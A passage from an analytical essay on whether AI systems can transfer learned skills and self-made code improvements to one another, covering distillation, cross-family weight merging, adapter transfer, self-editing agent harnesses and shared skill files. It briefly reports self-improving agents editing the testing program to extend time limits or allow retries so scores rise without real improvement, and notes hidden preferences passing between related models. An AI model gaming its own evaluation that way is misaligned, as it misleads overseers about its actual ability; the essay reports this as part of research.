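Birch computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is q − p, which here gives −0.30, −0.05 and +0.35. With a step size of 1, training would raise the first score by 0.30, raise the second by 0.05 and lower the third by 0.35, which produces the last row. In practice, the program works backwards from the scores to find a small change for each of Birch's weights. The loss can't go below 0.75, which it reaches when Birch's probabilities match Alder's exactly.

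An ordinary label would say only that the line contains an overflow. Alder's probabilities add that an off-by-one error was a reasonable second guess and that the line was very unlikely to be harmless. Developers often strengthen this extra information by dividing all the scores by a "temperature" T before converting them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)),

where zᵢ is the score for answer i. A temperature of 2 changes Alder's probabilities to about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely answers count for more.

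Matching the teacher's token probabilities is harder when the two models have different vocabularies, because the student has no probability for a token it doesn't have. FuseLLM, a distillation method for models from different families, first matches the teacher's tokens to the student's. A developer can also train the student on text the teacher writes. This avoids the problem and is the only choice if the teacher's owner reveals nothing else, but the text shows only the answer the teacher gave, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

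This procedure does not specify which of Birch's weights should hold the lesson. Birch relearns the skill as the training program searches for changes that work in Birch's own network, and the skill may end up in units that have no counterpart in Alder. Yudkowsky expected AIs to use shared data in a similar way, but he had raw data in mind. Alder's answers already reflect what Alder learned from its million cases, so Birch may need far fewer examples than Alder did.

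Birch learns only what Alder does on the inputs somebody chose. If none of them involves dates, Birch gets no direct training in how Alder finds faults in calendar programs. Birch also picks up Alder's mistakes, because the loss rewards agreement whether or not Alder is right. A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to match it. Hidden preferences can pass through unrelated data between models with a common origin, but they pass much less reliably between models without one. Since Birch keeps its own architecture and training rule, distillation doesn't give it any improvement in how Alder learns.

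### Matching units by what they respond to

In *Transport and Merge*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to translate the weights themselves. Their method resembles Yudkowsky's remedy for his two AIs and the apple, which was to show both AIs the same things and match their concepts. They ran a source model and a target model on the same 2,000 examples and recorded how strongly each unit responded. They then calculated the correlation ρᵢⱼ between every target unit i and every source unit j. This correlation is close to 1 if the two units respond strongly to the same examples.

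To turn these correlations into a matching, they used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving earth from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. It assigns each pair of units a share Qᵢⱼ so that the total mismatch,

Σ Qᵢⱼ (1 − ρᵢⱼ),

is as small as possible, apart from an adjustment that keeps the shares from becoming too concentrated. Every target unit must give out the same total, and every source unit must receive the same total. A source layer can thus have more units than the target layer, with each target unit corresponding to a blend of several source units. Cui and colleagues matched whole layers in the same way, since the models also had different numbers of layers.

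The matching works as a translation between the two models. Suppose a source unit recognises apples by computing 2 × roundness + 1 × redness, and the source stores roundness first and redness second. The target stores redness first and roundness second, with roundness at half the source's scale. For an object with a redness of 1 and a roundness of 6, the target's units hold 1 and 3. Copying the weights (2, 1) directly gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The translated weights are (1, 4), which give 1 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, the same answer as the source. Cui and colleagues proved that their method of moving weights is equivalent to translating the target's values into the source's terms, applying the source's weights and translating the result back. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the translation, and real units rarely represent a single clear property such as redness.

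They didn't trust the translation enough to replace whole layers, so in each set of weights they changed only those belonging to the 128 units that responded most strongly to the target's data. Mixing in about 5% to 15% of the source worked best. They could then train the target further while keeping the imported part fixed.

In the main experiments, the source was a Llama model with 8 billion weights and the target was a Llama with 1 billion, so the models differed mostly in size. A Malaysian version of the small model averaged 41.7% across the five subject groups of a Malay exam, then 44.5% after the merge and 46.5% after further training. The final score was 46.9% with a 32-billion-weight source and 45.9% with a 1-billion-weight source, which was no bigger than the target. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on a larger model's extra knowledge, and some of it probably came from the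 further training.

The method also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning and distillation in every domain compared. The comparison used scores rescaled within each domain, which show how the methods ranked but not how many points separated them.

Cui and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B into a small Llama trained on finance, which belongs to a different model family. The Llama's average score on three business and accounting tests rose from 32% to 34%, and to 35% with further training. This result is more relevant to Alder and Birch than the Malay one because the models had different vocabularies as well as different sizes, but the gain was smaller.

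### Moving adapters between families

It may be easier to move one fine-tuned skill than part of a whole model. Developers often store such a skill in an adapter, the small addition to the weights that LoRA trains. If a layer has a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the adapter adds

ΔW = BA,

where A is a table of 8 by 4,000 and B is a table of 4,000 by 8. Together they contain 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. A picks out eight features of the layer's input, and B determines how each of them changes the output.

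An adapter trained for a Qwen model doesn't fit a Llama. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, addressed this with a method called HeteroFusion. It pairs parts that have the same role, such as attention with attention, and counts layers from the end of each network so that the last ones correspond. A separate neural network takes both models' adapters as input and computes a correction to the target's B:

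new B = B + α × ΔB.

The target's A stays unchanged, so the adapter still responds to features that exist in the target. A filter also weakens signals that seem specific to one of the source models. Chen and colleagues trained this transfer network on 300 examples from each task, judging each correction by the errors the target made with it applied.

They tested HeteroFusion by moving skills from Qwen to Llama 3.1. The tasks involved extracting information from text, such as the names in a film query or the relations between people and places in a news report. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The last column is for separate Llama specialists, each trained on the full data for one task:

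| Source of the text | Llama trained on the small data set | Distillation (FuseLLM) | HeteroFusion | Llama specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MIT-Movie) | 79.5 | 78.2 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Tweets (TweetNER7) | 56.1 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 62.6 |
| News (New York Times) | 63.1 | 52.8 | 62.3 | 91.0 |
| News (CoNLL04) | 60.9 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 69.0 |
| Vehicles (FindVehicle) | 82.8 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 79.5 |
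| Manufacturing (FabNER) | 63.3 | 62.2 | 77.5 | 83.8 |
| Average | 67.6 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 78.4 |

The first column is the important comparison because that Llama learned from the same small data set without help from Qwen. HeteroFusion beat it by 3.8 points on average, which is good evidence that something useful passed between the families. But nearly two thirds of the advantage came from the manufacturing texts, and HeteroFusion did slightly worse on two of the six tests. Qwen had more knowledge to pass on about manufacturing, where its specialist scored 97.0, compared with 83.8 for Llama's. Adding specialists from a third family, Mistral, left the average at 71.3.

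The models came from three different families, although all three are transformers. HeteroFusion also needed access to the weights of both models, a target model that already had its own adapter, and labelled examples of the tasks. Distillation did worse than training on the small data set alone, but Chen and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method, and developers who tuned distillation for these tasks might get better results.

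Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, did without examples and training altogether. Their method looks only at the two models' weights. For each table of weights W, it calculates a singular value decomposition,

W ≈ UΣVᵀ,

which describes the table as a list of input directions (the columns of V), the output direction that each one leads to (the columns of U) and the strength of each connection (Σ). The method keeps the strongest few hundred directions in each model and finds a linear map that turns the source's into the target's. It then passes the source's adapter through this map. The whole process takes about twenty minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

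Xia and colleagues tried it with Qwen, Llama and Google's open Gemma models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The best result was on difficult science questions, where an adapter transferred from another model raised Gemma's score from 71.4% to 75.2%, compared with 73.6% for an adapter trained on Gemma itself. On the same questions, an adapter from a small Qwen model raised Llama's score from 68.4% to 70.7%, almost as high as the 70.8% Llama reached with its own adapter.

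In 13 of the 16 comparisons, however, the imported adapter changed the base model's score by less than half a percent of its value. Some of these models had little to gain, since training an adapter directly hardly helped them either. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, direct training raised Llama from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the imported adapter raised it only to 56.7%. This is probably because the method pairs the two models' directions in order of strength, which doesn't guarantee that paired directions have the same function.

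### Padding or cutting weights to fit

In the crudest direct method, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) padded a smaller model with zeros until it had the shape of a larger one, then averaged the two without trying to match their parts (*Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*).

Padding by itself is harmless. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) from the previous section still returns its input if it gains a third hidden unit whose weights are all zero. An extra transformer layer is harmless for a similar reason. Each layer adds its result to the values it receives, so a layer with zero weights passes them on unchanged. When Fan and colleagues padded Qwen2.5-14B to the size of Qwen2.5-32B, its score on school maths was 88.0%, compared with 87.8% before. They then mixed the two:

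new model = (1 − λ) × padded 14B + λ × 32B.

On school maths, the result depended heavily on λ:

| Share of the 32B model (λ) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 88.0 | 80.6 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 45.0 | 86.0 | 90.5 | 90.1 |

An equal mixture of two good models could barely do arithmetic, as the apple problem predicts when two networks store the same knowledge in different places. Adding a small amount of one model to the other did less harm and sometimes helped. Over 16 tests, the 14B model averaged 70.44% and the 32B model 74.24%. Fan and colleagues report 75.25% for the merged model, but they got this figure by taking the best of four mixtures separately for each test, which raises the average even if the differences are due to luck. The best single mixture, with 98% of the 32B model, averaged 74.81%, about half a point more than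 the 32B model alone.

They also cut a large model down to the size of a small one by discarding the layers and units that didn't fit. The 32B model cut to the size of the 14B model scored 1.1% on school maths. But when they cut the 32B model to the size of a 3B model and mixed 1% of the result into that 3B model, its average score rose from 54.6% to 55.5%.

Fan and colleagues also added random noise in place of the cut-down model to test whether any small disturbance would have the same effect. On school maths, mixing in 2% of the cut-down model raised the 3B model's score from 65.7% to 70.3%, while noise raised it to 68.1%, about half the gain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the mixture raised the score from 64.3% to 72.6%, while noise raised it only to 65.7%. The same 2% mixture lowered a programming score from 43.9% to 36.7%. Something specific to the larger model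 did pass to the smaller one, but it improved the smaller model's performance on some tasks and worsened its performance on others.

The models in each pair in these experiments came from the same Qwen generation and differed mainly in size. A follow-up, *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used source models that differed more in design and purpose. One was a Qwen3 programming model built as a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parts. The target was again the 3B model from the older Qwen2.5 generation, which is not a mixture of experts.

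Cutting the programming model by position lowered the target's average on three programming tests from 58.6% to 58.0%. Keeping the units most active on sample text instead raised it to 60.2%, while noise lowered it to 57.5%. With a source specialised in ranking search results, the target's score on that task rose from 13.8 to 15.2, but noise alone raised it to 14.5. The follow-up suggests that small mixtures work because related Qwen models have kept a compatible structure. If so, the method would probably fail between Alder and Birch, which come from rival companies.

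### Whether separately trained models represent things alike

Every method of translating weights assumes that the two models have learned similar features. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different models' representations become more alike as the models improve, because they are all learning about the same world. They called this the "platonic representation hypothesis."

Researchers can test for such convergence without knowing which unit in one model corresponds to which in the other. They give both models the same inputs and compare which inputs each model represents as similar. If both represent "apple" as closer to "pear" than to "tractor", and thousands of other comparisons also match, the models have organised the inputs in much the same way. A few regular rules could then be enough to convert one model's values into the other's, even if the models use entirely different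 units.

Cui and colleagues offer some evidence that language models converge. When they matched units by optimal transport, a few pairs accounted for a large part of the shares, so some units apparently had close counterparts in the other model. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the method must assign each unit's whole share even if nothing in the other model resembles that unit. Using the translated weights in the other model is a better test. They worked a little, but only for a limited set of units and in small proportions, and larger proportions did harm.

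Equal mixtures collapsed in the padding experiments, but this isn't evidence against convergence. Fan and colleagues didn't realign any units, so mixing two models with identical representations in a different order would also have caused a collapse. The evidence seems to fit a partial similarity, enough to gain a few points on a test but not enough for one model's layers to replace another's.

### Handing over internal states

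Two models with similar representations could also exchange them while they work, without putting them into words. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so a token conveys at most about 17 bits. The values passed between its layers for that token may be 4,000 two-byte numbers, or 64,000 bits. Much of that would be useless to another model, but it could include Alder's estimate of how suspicious a line of code is, even if Alder can't explain the estimate.

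Systems that combine an image model with a language model already pass learned knowledge between different designs. The image model turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a trained connector converts these into lists that the language model can process as if they were tokens. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in 2023, cites both this and the general practice of building new systems on the internal representations of existing ones.

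For Alder and Birch, someone with access to the internals of both models would have to train a connector for that pair, and perhaps retrain it whenever either model changed. Both models would also have to run at the same time. Birch would use Alder's skill at finding faults without learning it, so it would be no better at finding them once the connection ended.

Combining models while they run doesn't always help, either. A simpler approach merges the models' probabilities for each next token. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two such methods averaged 41.2 and 41.8 on the extraction tasks, far below every other method that could combine Qwen and Llama.

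### The dispute over the 2023 review

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AIs can exchange learned content. Besides the reuse of image models, it mentions image generators that people fine-tuned in different ways and then successfully merged by averaging their weights. It concludes that, contrary to what Yudkowsky wrote about the apple, the thoughts of such networks are "not remotely" in different languages.

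Several readers disagreed in the comments. One was surprised by the verdict and would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because they thought one language model could train on another's outputs but any more direct exchange of knowledge was "approximately impossible". Another also sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that developers mostly retrained their systems from scratch, which would be very surprising if Hanson were right.

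A third reader replied that averaging also worked for language models if they shared starting weights and early training. The first reader answered that this condition ruled out the vast majority of pairs of models. That seems right, and it also weakens the review's example. Image generators fine-tuned from one base are like two versions of Alder, but Yudkowsky's argument was about AIs that had learned separately.

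One reader suggested another reason for the lack of exchange, which was that it would bring little benefit. Most language models are trained on much the same text, so a language model would gain less from another language model than from an image model. The reader expected people to be able to join a model trained on code to one trained on other text, and looked forward to progress in the next two or three years.

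The work of 2025 and 2026 partly supports this reader's view. HeteroFusion and *Transport and Merge* moved something useful between Qwen and Llama, which share neither starting weights nor a vocabulary, so direct exchange is no longer close to impossible. HeteroFusion also gained most where Qwen had much more knowledge than Llama, as one would expect if part of the problem had been a lack of useful knowledge to transfer. But both methods needed sample data, the larger gains also needed training, and the average improvement between model families was only two to four points. Cross-LoRA needed no data or training, but it usually changed almost nothing.

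One reader proposed a stricter test, in which one model is trained on text that mentions a fact and another on text that doesn't, and researchers then try to move the fact from the first to the second. None of these experiments did that, since they measured scores on whole sets of questions. The test would hardly matter for a single fact, because the first model could output it as text. It is more important for knowledge that a model can't express in text. Distillation is still the more general method for transferring that knowledge, since it doesn't require the two models to be similar internally.

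On balance, Yudkowsky was right that separately trained AIs can't directly use each other's learned content, and the review dismissed his apple analogy too quickly. But Hanson was right that this content would spread anyway, mostly through text and outputs that other models learn from. His argument about standards also helps explain why direct transfer works at all, since HeteroFusion can pair one model's attention with another's only because both companies build transformers. In 2008, Yudkowsky allowed that AIs with the same architecture and the same programmers might exchange learned content "with a fair amount of work", and this is now roughly true of models from rival companies.

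## Whether changes to an AI's own code and design work in other AIs

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade changes to their code, but at the time there was almost nothing to test this on. Several AI systems now rewrite their own harnesses, and researchers have run the rewritten harnesses with other models.

Suppose an AI called Alder improves its own code, and the owner of another AI, Birch, wants the same benefit. Birch must have the part that the change acts on, and that part must connect to the rest of Birch as it does in Alder. Birch or its developers must also be able to make the change, and the gain must not depend on details of Alder that Birch doesn't share. A change can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

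### An agent that edits its own harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known of these systems in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this about changes to a language-model agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead.

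It starts with one programming agent, which consists of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a very simple harness. The harness has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
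2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The model's weights and the code that manages the archive never change. Keeping the weaker agents was useful because two ancestors of the best final agent had scored below their own parents.

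After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents.

One of the system's edits let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, instead of handling the whole file at once. Others made it attempt a task several times, take its earlier attempts into account, and use another model to choose the best result. These are ordinary software improvements that don't seem specific to Claude.

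### The same harness with a different model

To test this, Zhang and colleagues kept the best harness and replaced the model. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 23.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 33.0% with the evolved one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5%, a bigger gain than the harness gave the model it had evolved with. The edits probably let Claude 3.7 use an ability that the original harness had held back, since Anthropic had reported a score of about 62% for the same model with the company's own harness.

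The swap was easy because both models take in text and return text and requests to use tools. The AIs Yudkowsky saw at conferences in 2008 had no such common interface. Neither model had to understand AI theory or the harness to benefit from it.

Later systems have produced similar results. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of that name, evolved a harness with a small Qwen model that also worked with two DeepSeek models. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness developed with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by between 3.8 and 23.3 percentage points. The table gives some of these results as percentages of tasks solved:

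| System | Harness developed with | Run with | Benchmark | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 45.0 | 75.0 |
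| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench | 61.1 | 69.4 |

SIFT, a faster system, also found harnesses that transfer. Testing every new agent takes most of the time and money in this kind of search, so Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, added a judge model that compares the code of each new agent with that of up to ten strong earlier ones. SIFT uses the wins and losses to estimate a strength θ for every agent, such that

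P(judge prefers agent i to agent j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent of strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons with an agent of strength 1. A comparison cost about 4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 tasks cost about $6. SIFT builds on the most promising agents without waiting for their test results.

With o3-mini, SIFT raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%. Fu and colleagues then tested two newer OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, with the best harnesses SIFT had found using o3-mini and using a Qwen model. Both scored higher on Polyglot than they had with the original harness.

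A common origin matters a lot for sharing weights, but it may not matter much for sharing harnesses. *HarnessNet* (2026) describes harnesses developed with Qwen3.5-9B for household tasks in a text-based simulation. With these harnesses, one of Google's Gemma models solved 68.8% of the test tasks, while Ornith, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, solved 49.5%. Without a harness, both had failed most of the tasks.

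### Combining changes from different versions

Some of these systems also pass improvements between versions while they run. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, two agents from different branches of the archive may attempt the same task. If only one succeeds, the other reads the record of the successful attempt, works out what made the difference, and writes something similar into its own code without copying any source files. Without this step, the final score on 60 Polyglot tasks was 74.6% instead of 93.2%, though each figure comes from a single run.

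*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) introduces ELITE, a method in which an agent adds a different feature to each of seven copies of itself, reads all the results, and rewrites the compatible features into one successor. In one round, one copy's command tool reported whether a command had failed, but it timed out when the output was very long. Another copy's tool could return 100,000 lines but didn't report failures. The successor's tool reported failures and could also return 100,000 lines.

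ELITE could combine the seven programs because a model can read code and identify what each part is for. Averaging them, as an owner might average the weights of seven copies, would have made no sense. But all seven copies came from the same parent, so combining their programs was much easier than combining features from Alder and Birch.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, ELITE raised the score with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the related Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but both used those same tasks to guide their search, while ELITE did not run its candidates on any benchmark. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a different starting harness, ELITE raised the score from 71.7% to 83.3%.

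Ren, Rong and colleagues tested two kinds of transfer. In the first, they kept DeepSeek and changed the tasks. The score of ELITE's agent rose from 64.0% to 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, another version of the benchmark, and from 64.0% to 69.3% on Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent scored slightly lower on both than its starting agent. These results concern whether an improvement helps the same AI with new tasks, which it could do without helping any other AI.

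The second test swapped harnesses between DeepSeek and Qwen-3.7-Plus. On Qwen, the harness that ELITE had developed with DeepSeek beat those of the two rival systems on all three benchmarks. On DeepSeek, the harness that ELITE had developed with Qwen came first or second on each benchmark. This is evidence that ELITE's harnesses transfer better than its rivals', but rankings don't show how much of the original gain remained after the swap.

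### When the gain stays with one model

The strongest evidence against easy transfer is in *VERSE*, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026). They took ten harnesses that various systems had developed with one small model and ran them, unchanged, with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. On repair tasks like those in SWE-bench, the average gain was close to zero. DeepSeek did worse with eight of the ten than with the plain starting harness.

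One harness did much better with Qwen, raising its score from 13.9% to 21.0%. Wang and colleagues compared the logs and found that, with the plain harness, Qwen had written every change to a file through the command line, where a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the whole command. On all eight tasks that Qwen failed with the plain harness but solved with the new one, a quoting error had stopped the change from reaching the file. The new harness included a tool that edited files without using the command line, and Qwen used it on every task. Wang and colleagues also tested both models with harnesses developed for Terminal-Bench, and none produced a similar jump. Edits on that benchmark never had to pass through that kind of quoting, so there was no such fault to fix.

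By contrast, a harness full of reminders about the small model's bad habits didn't help Qwen at all. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixes transfer when they address errors common to many models rather than one model's quirks. This fits the earlier successes, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's most useful edits also included a better editing tool. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they based it mainly on one successful harness. Most of the ten harnesses had also added less than five points with the original model, so there wasn't much gain to transfer.

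Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, reached a similar view by examining what evolved harnesses contain. They developed separate harnesses for three models and eight programming languages. The useful rules mostly prevented avoidable mistakes, such as editing the test files, submitting code that doesn't compile, or not running the relevant test. GPT-5-mini rarely made the mistakes these rules could detect, so it gained little in any language, even though it was the weakest of the three models with a standard harness. It failed because it couldn't find the fault or didn't know how to fix it, which rules about good working habits couldn't correct.

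They also found a case where, with the model unchanged, a rule missing from a harness mattered only in a new programming language. The harness, developed on JavaScript projects, told the agent to run the failing test before submitting its work. With C++ this was enough, because running the test also compiles the program. With TypeScript the instruction made the agent do worse than it did with a bare harness, because many TypeScript tests run without checking data types, and the benchmark's final check rejected programs with type errors.

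Whether an improvement transfers may also depend on which parts of the harness contain it. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a harness with GPT-5.4. It raised the Terminal-Bench scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 points. They then added its new parts to the starting harness one at a time. The tools, the memory and the code that monitors the agent's actions each helped GPT-5.4, but the general instructions alone made it worse. They infer that tools, memory and monitoring code transfer better than written advice about strategy, although they tested the separate parts only with GPT-5.4.

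Some apparent improvements may not be worth transferring. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that harnesses evolved on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks gave no average gain on new tasks, even with the same models. Fu and colleagues had to block changes to the testing program that extended time limits or allowed more retries, because these could raise a score without improving the agent.

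A developer can often fix a harness that transfers badly by letting the new model's agent edit it further. In the *VERSE* tests, one of the ten harnesses lowered DeepSeek's score from 28.1% to 24.7%, but after one round of further editing it raised the score to 33.3%. Most of the other harnesses didn't recover like this with DeepSeek, so having the skill and access to adapt a change doesn't guarantee a gain.

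### Written skills and memories

Agents can also share what they learn as text, which nearly any other model can read. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent writes from experience and loads when it faces a similar task. Alder's checklist of assumptions to test is an example. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-improving systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, whereas today's can use natural language.

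Skills written by one model often work well in others. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reports that skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 added about 35 to 44 percentage points to the scores of six other models. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), three models used each other's skills on three benchmarks, and in all 18 transfers the model scored higher than it did without skills.

Skills fitted to the receiver still tend to work better. *SkillRevise* (2026) compares skills that GPT-5.5 wrote with skills revised separately for each of four other models. The test used 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded. The last column shows how much of the gain from tailored skills each model got from GPT-5.5's:

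| Model | Solved without skills | With GPT-5.5's skills | With tailored skills | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 18% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 25% |

All four models could read the instructions, so they shared a common interface. They seem to have benefited by different amounts because some could follow GPT-5.5's ways of using tools and checking its work better than others. Without skills, Kimi solved as many tasks as Opus, but it gained far less from GPT-5.5's skills, so general ability at the tasks doesn't explain the difference.

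A skill can even be more useful to another model than to the model that wrote it. In *WikiSkill* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote skills for answering questions about office documents. The skills lowered the small model's score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised a larger Qwen model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model had apparently learned correct methods that it couldn't carry out reliably.

Borrowed skills can also hurt performance. In *SkillGen* (2026), 42% of 120 transfers between models raised the score by more than five points, but 30% lowered it. *OpenSkill* (2026) compares three methods of writing skills by having Claude Opus 4.6 write them and testing them on four weaker models. Those models did worse with one method's skills than with no skills.

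Pooling experience from several models seems to help. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on several models' records reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's records. A lesson that appears in several models' records is less likely to reflect one model's quirks, although the pooled records may simply have contained more information. In the same study, skills developed for one professional role lowered performance in another by about five to seven points.

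Skills also transfer more easily when they leave little to interpretation. The skills in *SkillCraft* (2026) are small procedures that an agent runs by filling in a few named values, much as a programmer calls a function. Four models from different companies succeeded every time on eight difficult tasks when they used skills Claude had written. A model needs less ability of its own to use a skill when a program carries out most of the steps.

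### How a new architecture spreads

Changing an AI's harness or skills doesn't change its model's weights or architecture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the program that trains its model, but they didn't try this because training is expensive. Most of the evidence on how design improvements spread therefore comes from improvements that people made.

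The transformer is the clearest example. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. In June 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which replaced this process with attention. Each piece of text produces a query q, a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers. The network compares one piece's query with every available key and uses the results to weight the values:

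output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d),

and d is the length of a key. In training, a computer can do this for every position in the text at once, which makes much better use of modern chips than reading in sequence. The idea was not entirely new, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, the transformer built on years of work on recurrent networks and attention.

OpenAI released its first GPT, a transformer, within a year of Google's paper introducing the design, and Google followed with BERT a few months later. Meta, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek eventually built their leading models on the same design. The companies outside Google could do this without its weights because they had the paper, some code, and engineers who could train a network.

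All three conditions held. A transformer takes in and produces the same kinds of data as a recurrent network and learns by the same kind of training, so developers could keep most of their text, software and chips. The leading companies could afford to train new models. Attention also worked just as well on tasks other than translation, which Google had originally used it for.

But the older networks didn't improve. Nobody could install attention in a trained recurrent network and keep all its abilities, so developers trained replacements. If Alder invented something as important as the transformer and Birch's owner adopted it, the owner would train a new model and give it Birch's name. The improvement would spread from one project to another without making any existing AI better. This hardly matters for a race between companies, but it might matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to improve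 itself.

A better training rule is easier to adopt, because the network's plan can stay the same. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published Lion, a rule that an automated search had found by changing and testing short programs. Lion combines the latest slope of the error with a running average of earlier ones, as momentum does, but then uses only the sign of the result:

new w = w − η × sign(β × v + (1 − β) × ∂L/∂w).

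Lion moves every weight by the same amount in each step, up or down, apart from a small extra term that shrinks large weights. The search that found it ran on small networks, so the researchers had to check that candidates still worked on larger ones before choosing Lion. Other developers can copy it in a few lines of code, but they have to choose a new step size, and Chen and colleagues found that its advantage depended on how many examples the network processed in each step.

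### Gains that depend on scale

Whether an improvement is worth adopting can also depend on the size of the receiving AI's training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues studied this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate suggested that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the important innovations that Gundlach's team tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team estimated that innovations it hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

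Much of the missing gain appeared in a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, a leading kind of recurrent network, at different scales. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extrapolated to the largest training runs, the results could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The gains from many of the other innovations depended little on scale.

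A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's error falls as a power of the computation C that goes into training it:

old design: L = C⁻ᵃ

new design: L = C⁻ᵇ.

To match the new design using C units of computation, the old one needs C^(b/a) units, so the new design is C^(b/a − 1) times as efficient. If b/a is 1.2, the new design is only 1.6 times as efficient at 10 units of computation, but 100 times as efficient at 10 billion. A researcher who tried both designs on small networks might not think the new one worth adopting.

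A design's advantage can also shrink as networks grow. Suppose another design halves the computation needed for small networks, but its error falls slightly more slowly, so that b/a is 0.95. Its advantage is then 2 × C^(−0.05), which disappears by the time C reaches a million. An AI that searches for better designs will do most of its tests on small networks, because large ones require too much computation, so some of its discoveries may lose their advantage even in its own successor.

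Publishing a design therefore doesn't spread its benefits evenly. If Alder's new architecture is like the transformer, a rival with as many chips as Alder's owner could gain a lot from copying it, while a university laboratory might gain very little, even though both could follow the published description equally well.

### AlphaEvolve

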